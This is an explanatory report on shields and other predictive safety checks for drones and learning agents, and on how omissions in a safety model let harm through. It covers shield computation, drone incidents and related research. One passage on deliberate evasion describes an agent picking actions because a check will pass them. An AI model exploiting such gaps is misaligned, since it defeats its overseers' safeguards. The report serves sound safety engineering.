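# What a predictive safety check leaves out: failures caused by consequences outside its model

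## What a predictive safety check does and where its boundary lies

A predictive safety check predicts the consequences of a proposed action, then allows, blocks or replaces the action depending on the prediction. Engineers build such checks for machines that choose their own actions, such as drones, robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, software agents that run commands on a computer. These checks are appealing because the machine's own choices need not be trustworthy, as long as the prediction is good enough to stop the bad ones in time.

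A delivery drone operator might simulate each planned flight before take-off, using a map of buildings, a wind forecast and the expected air traffic, and cancel any flight that comes too close to something. A drone could pass this check easily, cross a paddock at 40 metres, drop its parcel and return without touching anything. But its noise could make a horse in the paddock bolt and throw its rider. The simulation would have predicted the drone's path correctly, down to the times and distances, but it could not have predicted the fall because it did not include the horse, the rider or sound.

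That flight is invented, but complaints about drone noise are real, and a drone can cause them without ever colliding with anything. Rowe (2026), in *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones*, reported that residents of a Texas neighbourhood objected to the constant noise and low flights of Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery service. The suburb is near a large Amazon warehouse and bears the brunt of the service's expansion, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas*.

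### The parts of a check

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is a move the agent can make. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model made of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example of an MDP, in which a drone moves across a grid where some cells hold buildings. From one cell, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability p. With probability 1 − p, a southwest wind carries it diagonally into a building.

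A safety rule states which outcomes are unacceptable. In the grid, the rule is not to crash into a building. Given a model and a rule, a check can calculate a predicted risk r(s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to an unacceptable outcome within some number of steps. The check allows the action if r(s, a) is no higher than a chosen threshold. One kind of predictive safety check is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions at run time.

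The model behind the prediction can be a handwritten grid like this one, a simulator built from physical equations, or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. The choice affects how far the result should be trusted. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model depends on its training data and on the hope that it generalises. In this report, "safety model" means whichever description of the world the check uses.

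### Five sides of the boundary

Every safety model stops somewhere, and the boundary is the limit of what it represents. It has five sides:

- Variables, the quantities the model tracks. The grid model leaves out temperature as irrelevant to safety, which is fair until a cold morning weakens the battery.
- Actors, the people, animals and machines in it. A model of air traffic may hold every helicopter in the district and no birds.
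- Channels of action, the ways one thing can affect another. A drone can upset a second drone without touching it, because the air beneath its rotors is unstable, an effect that *DCAD* (2019), a paper on drone swarms, describes as downwash.
- Time horizon. A 20-second prediction can show the drone dodging a helicopter, but not running out of battery ten minutes later because of the detour.
- The list of harms. A check that scores only collisions gives a quiet flight and a deafening one the same verdict.

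All five parts appear in a simulation that Amazon engineers published in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026). ("DAA" is detect-and-avoid.) The simulation compares rules for last-moment dodging and does not vet individual flights, but it has the same parts as a check that would. The simulated drone meets four types of crewed aircraft: helicopters, fixed-wing planes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. Wind varies with height but always blows from one direction, a simplification the engineers defend on the grounds that an encounter lasts under 20 seconds and covers less than a kilometre. The only harm counted is a collision, which means that an aircraft enters a cylinder around the drone, 7 metres in radius and 7 metres tall, or that a balloon comes within 17.5 metres.

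The simulation is informative about consequences inside that boundary, including harm done by the safety measure itself. Across 10,000 encounters, the better dodging rule cut collisions from 980 to 34, and nine of those 34 would not have happened without the dodge. The engineers could count the nine because the simulation checks for collisions. It does not check for frightened horses, so a dodge that avoided a collision but frightened a horse would count as a success.

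Buildings and other drones never appear as intruders in these encounters. The engineers account for them by confining every dodge to a tube around the planned path, 30 metres in radius in the main experiments. This is a reasonable way to handle the omission, because limiting the drone's movements lets the model stay small. However, it protects only against hazards that stay outside the tube and need contact to do harm.

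Of the five sides, the list of harms has the most influence on the others. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose equipping AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. How much the model must cover therefore depends on the specification. If the specification names only collisions, noise is not relevant to it, and a model without sound meets the requirement. The usual choice of subject matter narrows the model further. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that world models tend to cover physics, although the unforeseen consequences of an AI system's actions fall just as much on the human social world.

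A harm outside one check's boundary may still be considered in another review. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Draft Environmental Assessment* (2024) for Prime Air's site in Tolleson, Arizona, includes a technical noise report and an appendix on biological resources. But it assesses the site as a whole, so it cannot stop the particular flight over the paddock.

### Causes and effects outside the model

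Let x stand for everything the safety model represents and y for everything it leaves out. Leaving out y can make the check fail in two ways.

An unmodelled cause is something in y that changes what happens to x. The model represents the harm, but the predicted risk of it is wrong. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* gives the timeline from the US transport safety board's early findings. Ground crews scanned the surrounding area from a rooftop at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday. At 09:49 the first drone hit the crane, on a route planned at about 200 feet above the ground. The second hit it while the crane operator was still looking into the first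 impact. Hitting a tall object is one of the most familiar harms for a drone operator, but the information from that morning's scan did not include the crane.

An unmodelled effect is a consequence of the action for something in y. Such an effect can occur even when r(s, a) is exactly right. The horse bolted on a flight whose collision risk was negligible. A more accurate prediction of the drone's path would not have changed the verdict, because the model had no variable for whether a rider fell. The related term "side effect" covers any undesired effect that is not part of the task, whether or not the model represents it.

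Researchers who wrote logical descriptions of actions encountered both parts of this problem decades ago. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to work, which is called the qualification problem, or all its consequences, which is called the ramification problem. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) credits the first name to McCarthy in 1977 and the second to Finger in 1987. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives the standard example of the qualification problem: to start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tail pipe. The absence of a crane on the route is the same sort of condition.

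A single omission can make a safety check miss two effects. In 2021, ravens in the Canberra suburb of Harrison began attacking delivery drones run by Wing, a Google sister company, and Wing paused its service there. *Google delivery drones return after raven attack* (Thorn, 2021) reports that an ornithologist hired by the company found a pair protecting three chicks, and that flights resumed once the chicks had fledged. It seems that the flights disturbed the nest, which no ordinary collision model would include, and that the disturbed birds then became a threat to the drones. In symbols, the action changes y, and y later changes x. A model without birds would miss the harm to the ravens and then underestimate the chance of losing a drone.

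It is uncertain how much of the loop the drones created. Wing's letter to a customer, quoted in DroneDJ's *Tetchy raven attacks pause Wing drone deliveries in Oz suburb* (2021), described birds swooping at moving objects, as is common in nesting season. But AVweb's *Raven attacks suspend drone delivery service* reported that the birds seemed to be refining their tactics, which suggests that repeated flights had changed their behavior. If so, the risk would depend on how often the drones came, and an operator could not estimate it from earlier quiet flights as if it were a background risk like weather.

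### Failures of other kinds

In all these cases, an action passes the check, or would pass it, and harm follows. Several other failures look the same from the outside but need different fixes.

A model may include a quantity but give it the wrong value. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical reach of the tube to 15 metres and left the sideways reach at 30, the better dodging rule became the worse one, leaving 12.7% of the original number of collisions against 8.8% for the other rule. An operator who entered the wrong height would pick the wrong rule, even though nothing was missing from the model. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes "parameter uncertainty", about the values that go into a risk model, from "completeness uncertainty", about contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Its guidance adds that some omissions are deliberate. For example, analysts may skip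 fires started by earthquakes because resources are short. They may also miss a failure mechanism because nobody has recognised that it exists.

Sensors can also misread something the model does represent. Amazon's engineers allow for the possibility that the drone's detection software will mistake the tip of a cell tower for a hovering aircraft. A shield can guarantee that the drone never enters a state marked "collision", as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts it, but it cannot guarantee that the vision system classified the object correctly. In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich likewise lists sensor failures separately from errors in models.

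A badly stated goal is dangerous, but it doesn't remove anything from the safety model. Dietterich imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible, which, taken literally, could mean injuring pedestrians. A check that represents pedestrians would predict the injuries and block the manoeuvre, whatever the goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) stresses that harmful side effects can also occur when the agent's goal is exactly what its user wants.

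Deliberate evasion differs from the other cases because it may exploit the same gap. Someone, or the agent itself, chooses an action because the check will pass it. An omission that ordinary flights would encounter once in 100,000 can come up every time once someone is looking for it. Wang and colleagues therefore refuse to count a safeguard's success against random faults as evidence that it withstands an adaptive adversary.

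### Hard cases

Real incidents are not always easy to classify. The Tolleson crane was an unmodelled cause, because the procedure did not account for a new obstacle going up before midday. It resembles a sensing failure, since the operator was relying on an observation almost three hours old, but the 06:58 scan was accurate when the crew made it. Amazon's response is consistent with this classification. DroneDJ reported after the crash that the company had found no fault with the drones or their technology and had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

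A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. Saisubramanian and colleagues, who collect this and the next two examples, add that the problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. The cause may have been a sensor error. It may also have been that the machine's model included only floor, furniture and dirt, and not a person lying down, in which case it could not have classified any sensor reading as hair. One cannot tell which without knowing the machine's internal categories.

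The gulls of Boston are a simpler case. They stood in the road and did not move, so self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of them. The goal was sound, and the cars had evidently detected the birds, but their model left out the fact that a car edging forward startles a gull into leaving. This is the same loop as with the ravens, except that here the omission made the cars too cautious, and the developers later added the missing knowledge.

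When a car speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian, the failure could be classed as an unmodelled effect or as a badly stated goal, and the incident itself doesn't settle which. The classification depends mostly on what the word "goal" covers. Here, the list of harms is part of the safety model's boundary, so if the list omits soaked pedestrians, the soaking is an unmodelled effect. Many designers instead write harms into the agent's objective as penalties, and for them the same omission is a badly stated goal.

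The wind in the grid model is harder to classify, because a single probability p represents the whole atmosphere. When a storm blows the drone into a wall, one engineer may conclude that p was too high and another that the model needed a weather variable. The NRC acknowledges that its own scheme has a similarly unclear boundary between uncertainty about a model's form and uncertainty about its parameters. Re-estimating p from a year of flights would make it correct on average but still wrong on the day of the storm, which favours calling the failure an omission. Over the whole year, though, the models with and without a weather variable could predict the same number of crashes.

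## How a shield computes which actions are safe

A shield comes with a proof that the agent cannot break the safety rule, however little it has learned. This is an unusually precise guarantee for a predictive safety check. The proof starts from the safety model, so its value depends on what the model contributes at each step of the computation. Shields were first added to reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, where an agent without a shield may have to crash a few times before it learns to avoid crashing.

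### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, and the agent picks one. A post-shield checks the action the agent has picked and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. Both use the same set of safe actions, so the choice between them is mostly an engineering decision. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while a post-shield works with any agent, including one that is already trained.

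Post-shields make it harder to assign rewards. If the agent proposes flying into a wall, the shield might substitute a turn that earns a reward. If the agent credits that reward to its own proposal, flying into walls can become part of its best strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will replace the proposal every time. They also consider punishing the agent for each replaced proposal, but the final strategy may still contain unsafe actions. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because an agent trained only with a shield may be dangerous without it.

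### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the computation with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The safety rule requires the water level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the inlet valve to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The model gives only ranges for the flow. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The agent's task is to save energy, but energy use plays no part in the shield's computation.

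The algorithm turns the model and the rule into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any outcome that the model permits. The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state; otherwise, the agent wins. The agent therefore has to be ready for every outcome the model permits, however unlikely.

The algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states:

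1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Examine each remaining state. If every action there has at least one possible outcome in a dangerous state, mark that state as dangerous too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds no new states.

The unmarked states form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie inside the region, so it can stay there forever. The shield allows exactly these actions. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game, and the tank's game has 602 states.

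The tank's shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may come in and none go out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is still legal. From 94 it can reach the illegal level of 100, and an alarm set at 99 litres would go off too late to prevent that.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as the model and the rule allow. It blocks an action only if, after taking it, the agent could no longer guarantee avoiding a violation in every environment that fits the model.

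The same procedure works on the drone grid in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Cell 4A has one building to its east, in cell 5A, and another to its northeast, in 5B. Whether the drone flies north or east from 4A, the wind can push it into 5B. Cell 4A is therefore dangerous, so the shield keeps the drone out of it.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that guards against every possible outcome can leave the agent with no safe action. For example, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically enough. A probabilistic shield therefore uses the probabilities in the Markov decision process and allows a risk of up to ε over the next h steps.

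Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already bad, and 0 if s is not bad and no steps remain. The predicted risk of an action is then a weighted average over the states it may lead to:

r(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The value x(s, h) is the smallest r(s, a) among the actions available in s. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most ε.

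In the drone grid, let p = 0.95, so that the wind diverts the drone to the northeast 5% of the time. Suppose that cells 3B and 4B carry no risk. The two moves that the review works through then have these risks, given at least two steps of lookahead:

| Cell and move | Calculation | Risk | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A, east | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 | 1 | blocked | blocked |
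| 4A, north | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 | allowed | blocked |
| 3A, east | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 | 0.0475 | allowed | blocked |
| 3A, north | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 | 0 | allowed | allowed |

Moving east from 3A is risky only because the drone usually arrives in 4A, where the better of the two moves still has a 5% chance of a crash. With a lookahead of one step, the shield would compute a risk of 0 for the move.

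Keeping each action's risk under the threshold doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays under it, because the calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, and the agent may not. The review gives an example with a limit of 0.1 over four steps, in which a policy can take a certain risky action once without exceeding the limit. The shield allows that action at every step because a safe continuation is always available, so an agent that keeps choosing it exceeds the limit. If a drone made the move with a 0.0475 risk of crashing at ten such corners on one route, its chance of crashing would be about 39%. A shield that tracked past risks would prevent this, but the review describes such methods as conservative and hard to compute.

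The lookahead h matters just as much. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varies h in several simulated tasks, with a risk threshold of 5% and 100 repetitions of each configuration. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with higher rewards, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the "gravity" task, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in.

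| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads, unsafe runs | Gravity, unsafe runs | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, 40.1% of runs were unsafe both with no shield and with a shield that had 75 steps of lookahead. An engineer who raised the lookahead from 6 to 75 steps and saw no change could easily conclude that lookahead didn't matter. In the gravity task, safety improves gradually as the lookahead increases, but the agent loses nearly all its reward as a result.

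### Experiments with shielded agents

The review reports two experiments with simulated delivery drones. In the first, a second drone tries to collide with the delivery drone. The researchers trained the delivery drone with and without a worst-case pre-shield. They rewarded it for reaching the target and penalized it for violating the safety rule and, slightly, for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward.

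The second experiment replaces the hostile drone with wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the agent's drone in a direction that varies from cell to cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead with the risk threshold ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05, and lower thresholds led to fewer violations. Agents learned faster and earned higher rewards with the two shields that tolerated some risk than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. These agents flew between the buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent did, while the agent with the zero-risk shield flew all the way around the buildings.

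In simulations by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded car never hit a wall while learning to drive around a block, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, their shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting the agent's performance.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that adds shields to standard training code. In one test, an agent crosses tiles beside lava with a 10% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it fell only a few times.

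These experiments are good evidence that the computation works and that safety need not reduce performance much. They provide little evidence about what happens when the model omits something, because the shield's model closely matches the simulated world. An object such as a crane cannot appear in that world without also being in the model. Alshiekh and colleagues describe their grid-world models as precise, and Pranger and Könighofer's library generates the shield's model from the definition of the environment.

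### The guarantee as an argument

Outside the simulator, the guarantee depends on four premises:

1. The model contains all the dynamics of the environment that are relevant to the safety rule.
2. The shield has the correct current state.
3. The rule lists every outcome that counts as a harm.
4. A safe action exists at the start.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that an agent behind a worst-case shield never breaks the rule. For a probabilistic shield, they imply only that each allowed action leaves a way to keep the risk over the next h steps at or below ε. Getting from "the agent never breaks the rule" to "the agent does no harm" requires premise 3, which no proof about the model can establish.

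The review states that "the shield's correctness depends on the model being correct". Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, because without a model there would be no way to know which actions to allow.

If the model is incomplete, the shield can allow an action that leads directly to a violation. Suppose a new pump delivers 3 litres a second to the water tank. At 93 litres, the shield still lets the valve open. Three seconds later, if nothing has flowed out, the tank would need to hold 102 litres.

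When the shield's observations no longer fit anything the model permits, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Every action is allowed from then on, so the shield stops protecting anything as soon as observations prove its model wrong. This makes mathematical sense, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

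An engineer could treat a mismatch between the model and the environment as a warning. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing methods for using a model that is "fixed and assumed correct", and proposes detecting violated assumptions at run time and repairing the specification.

If the shield is given the wrong current state, it looks up the wrong row of the table. Suppose the drone is in cell 4A but its navigation system reports 3A. At ε = 0.05 the shield allows a move east, for which the table gives a risk of 0.0475, but from 4A the drone is certain to hit the building. This happens even though every entry in the table is correct. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, users generally have to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake there would have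 the same effect. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) offers a guarantee for unreliable perception, but only if the true pattern of perception errors lies within a set that the method has estimated.

If the rule omits a harm, the shield can correctly calculate every risk the rule covers and still allow an action that causes that harm, as with the horse in the paddock.

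If no safe action exists from the very start, nobody can compute a shield. The review's advice is to lower the safety requirements if possible. Sometimes the requirements contradict each other. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces simple explanations of why no shield can satisfy them.

The agent may also leave the winning region during operation. When ε is 0.03, a gust might carry the drone into 4A, where the shield allows neither move in the table. The shield then needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available. The less risky of the two moves is north, which still has a 5% chance of a crash. The shield is working as designed, but the drone's risk is above the limit its operator chose.

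### Shields without a given model

Engineers rarely have a complete model, so several methods learn some or all of it from data. These methods all weaken premise 1 by accepting a model that may be wrong early on or wrong with some probability. They differ in how they treat untried actions.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts with no knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state. As the agent explores, the method records sequences of actions and observations. An algorithm then builds a small Markov decision process by merging situations whose recorded futures are statistically similar. The method computes a new shield from this model after every 1,000 training episodes. During training, the model treats an action with unknown effects as leaving safety unchanged, so that the agent can explore. In the final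 shield, the same action counts as a violation, which keeps the agent to what it has explored.

The researchers tested this on 24 slippery grid worlds with pits, repeating each experiment 30 times. In the larger "zigzag" worlds, shielded agents learned to reach the goal and avoid the pits sooner than unshielded agents. In one of these worlds, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents after about twice as many. But both kinds of agent consistently fell into pits in the early episodes, when the shields were based on little information. In worlds where the pits were further from the best path, shielding made hardly any difference.

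The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also allows untried actions, because blocking them would stop necessary exploration. It can block one if the learning algorithm classifies it as similar to an action that ended badly, but it cannot prevent the first accident of a new kind.

The method of Brorholt and colleagues needs more information at the start, because engineers must supply the graph of possible transitions. It then estimates the probabilities as intervals while the agent explores. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a "robust" shield blocks the action and an "optimistic" shield allows it. A robust shield can keep blocking an action for lack of data, because the block prevents the agent from collecting that data. To avoid this, 5% of the time the agent picks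 at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. In a simulated aircraft task, robust shields kept the agent on an imperfect route that it knew well, even though a safer unexplored route might have existed.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned world model for settings too complex for an explicit table of states. The shield samples possible futures from the model and hands control to a backup policy if too many of them break the rule. The paper illustrates the problem with a short lookahead using a robot on a conveyor belt that ends in acid. By the time the acid is two squares away, the robot can no longer escape. The method adds a "safety critic", a network that estimates longer-term costs, so that the robot can learn to avoid the belt without a longer simulation.

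The 2023 paper gives error bounds only for a perfect model of the dynamics. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends them to learned models. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within an error e, with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs at least (2/e²) · ln(2/δ) sampled futures. For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, it needs about 3,000.

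The bound also requires the learned distribution of next states to be close to the true one in every state, which is harder to achieve than drawing enough samples. The permitted difference, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is e²/(2n²) for a lookahead of n steps. With the same error e and 20 steps, this is about 0.000003. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and note that it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. In one simulated navigation task, the best version of their method had about 9,400 safety violations during training, against 25,000 for a comparable agent that learned from penalties alone. That is a large improvement, but it falls far short of a worst-case shield's guarantee.

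None of these methods learns what counts as harm. Tappler and colleagues reduce each location to its terrain and any neighbouring pits before learning begins, and Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari shields depend on experts to label unsafe states. More flight data could show that the wind is stronger than expected, but not that frightening a horse is bad.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building shields from limited data. The method samples each action many times in a simulator and computes a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with a stated confidence, 95% in the experiments. The shield then guards against the worst case in that set. It also keeps a running budget of the remaining risk to stop repeated small risks from adding up. In tests on variants of three simulated environments,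 these shields met the required safety level, while shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. The extra caution lowered rewards when data were scarce, and sometimes there was too little data to build a shield at all.

This method cannot establish from data alone that an outcome is impossible. If 1,000 trials of an action never lead to a particular state, the 95% interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for the probability of reaching it runs from 0 to about 0.37%. When the graph of transitions is unknown, they assume a minimum probability for every transition that can happen. With enough samples, an engineer can then be confident that the data include all of them. The assumption is reasonable for a slippery floor. But a crane that goes up beside a route once in several years will be missing from almost any flight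 log, and setting the minimum at 1% amounts to assuming that it cannot appear.

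## Causes the model leaves out

In the drone grid, the shield allows a move east from cell 3A because a constant 5% chance of a diversion gives a crash risk of 0.0475, just under the limit of 0.05. Suppose instead that the chance is 5% on calm days and 25% on windy days, and that one day in five is windy. (These weather figures are invented.) The model has no variable for the weather, so the shield still calculates a crash risk of 0.0475 every day.

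If q is the day's chance of a diversion, the drone reaches cell 4A with probability 1 − q, and from there even the better move ends in a crash with probability q. The true risk is therefore (1 − q) · q, or 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 on a windy day. Averaged over all days, it is 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.1875 = 0.0755. The average risk exceeds the limit, and the risk on windy days is almost four times the limit.

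More data would only partly help. A year of flight logs would show diversions on 9% of moves, and a model using that single figure would put the risk at 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819. The shield would block the move every day, including the four days in five when the move is within the limit. The estimate is also slightly too high, because the model treats each gust as independent of the last, but a drone that has just flown undisturbed to 4A is probably flying on a calm day. If the operator had set the limit at 0.1, the same model would allow the move every day, even on windy days.

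### Giving the wind a place in the model

An engineer could add the weather to the state, so that the drone is in "3A, calm" or "3A, windy" but cannot see which. This model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but do not fully reveal it. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates the belief after every move.

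The drone begins the day with a 20% belief that it is windy. If the wind diverts it once on a harmless stretch of the route, Bayes' rule raises that belief to 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56%, and the risk of flying east from 3A becomes about 0.125. Undisturbed moves lower the belief slowly, and the drone needs 12 in a row before the risk drops below 0.05. With this wider model, the shield blocks the move at first and allows it once there is enough evidence of a calm day.

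In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call a hidden quantity of this kind a known unknown. The agent can't observe it, but the model includes it as a variable, so the agent can reason about its possible values. In the original grid, the wind's strength was an unknown unknown. Even if the wind had blown the drone sideways ten times that morning, no entry in the shield's table would have changed. These terms describe what the model includes, so the wind's strength can be an unknown unknown even if the people who built the model know that some days are windy.

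### Shields that do not know the current state

Several research groups have built shields for agents that cannot fully observe their situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ignores probabilities and tracks only the set of states the agent could be in. After each action, the shield collects every state the action could have led to from any state in the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if, from every set that might result, the agent can still avoid the bad states with certainty.

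In one simulated task, an agent with a limited view must reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. The shield blocks more moves as the number of places the robot could be grows. The agent can then spend a turn scanning the whole grid, which narrows down the possible positions again. Across six tasks, an unshielded agent averaged 3,153 violations during 5,000 episodes of learning, while a shielded agent had none.

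This kind of shield doesn't use probabilities, so the hidden wind cannot cause it to make errors. Like the earlier worst-case shield, it would keep the drone out of 4A in any weather. But it needs a list of every transition that can happen. Carr and colleagues prove that, for a rule that only forbids certain states, the list may include transitions that never occur but may not omit any that do. They write that if the model doesn't meet this condition, a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible. The crane in Tolleson made a collision possible on an ordinary stretch of route, and a list compiled from the morning's scan would not have included that transition.

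Tracking sets of positions takes a lot of computation, since a grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10^19 of them. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce this computation in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* by dividing the problem into parts with a shield for each. A quadrant of 16 cells has only 65,535 sets, although each part must also include the neighbouring cells that the agent might enter. They report computing shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle.

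The other drawback is caution, because the shield has to keep two positions in the set if a camera could mistake one for the other even once in a million frames. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller set. Its method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to choose a set of guesses large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only the actions that are safe in every state in the set. The paper tests this on a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera.

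This would help the drone that was in 4A while its navigation system reported 3A. If the set contained both cells, the shield would block the fatal move east and still allow north at a limit of 0.05. At a limit of 0.03, it would block both moves. Scarbro and colleagues call a situation with no permitted action a stuck state, and suggest treating it as an early warning that the machine should stop or hand control to a person.

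The 95% applies only if the new observations resemble the labelled examples. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* notes that a new controller can break this condition just by taking the machine to different places. Its method instead estimates a range for the error rate in each state, and allows an action only if the action is probably safe under every belief that fits those ranges. The paper finds that the set-tracking shield may be too conservative to be usable. But its own version with a full guarantee does not scale to the largest models tested, and it assumes that engineers know the dynamics exactly. It can handle a hidden fact only if somebody has already listed that fact as a possible state.

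### Treating the outside world as an opponent

An engineer who can't model the weather can still treat it as an opponent, as the water-tank shield did with flow rates. Here the opponent picks the chance of a diversion from a range before each move. For the drone's move east from 3A, different assumptions give these results:

| Assumed chance of a diversion | Calculated risk |
|---|---|
| 0.05 on every move | 0.0475 |
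| 0.25 on every move | 0.1875 |
| Anything from 0.05 to 0.25, chosen before each move | 0.2375 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, chosen before each move | 1 |

In the third row, the opponent keeps the air calm until the drone reaches 4A, then sends the strong wind, which gives a risk of 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375. No day in the example behaves like that, so this overstates even the windy-day risk. The interval method similarly lets perception error rates change at every step, partly so that the guarantee holds however the errors vary, and partly because recalculating from the whole history would take too long.

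As the last row shows, an opponent with unlimited control of the wind can make the move end in a crash every time. To allow any flights, an engineer has to decide how bad the wind can get, and that decision is another modelling assumption. A range of 0.05 to 0.25 covers a mistake about how often windy days occur, but it doesn't cover a storm that diverts the drone on 60% of moves, or anything involving cranes.

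Even when its limits cover the real conditions, the worst-case shield blocks the move more often than needed. At a threshold of 0.05, it blocks the move every day of the year to prevent it on one day in five. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what other routes are available. A drone that can fly north from 3A at no risk loses very little, but one whose only route runs through 4A can't deliver anything.

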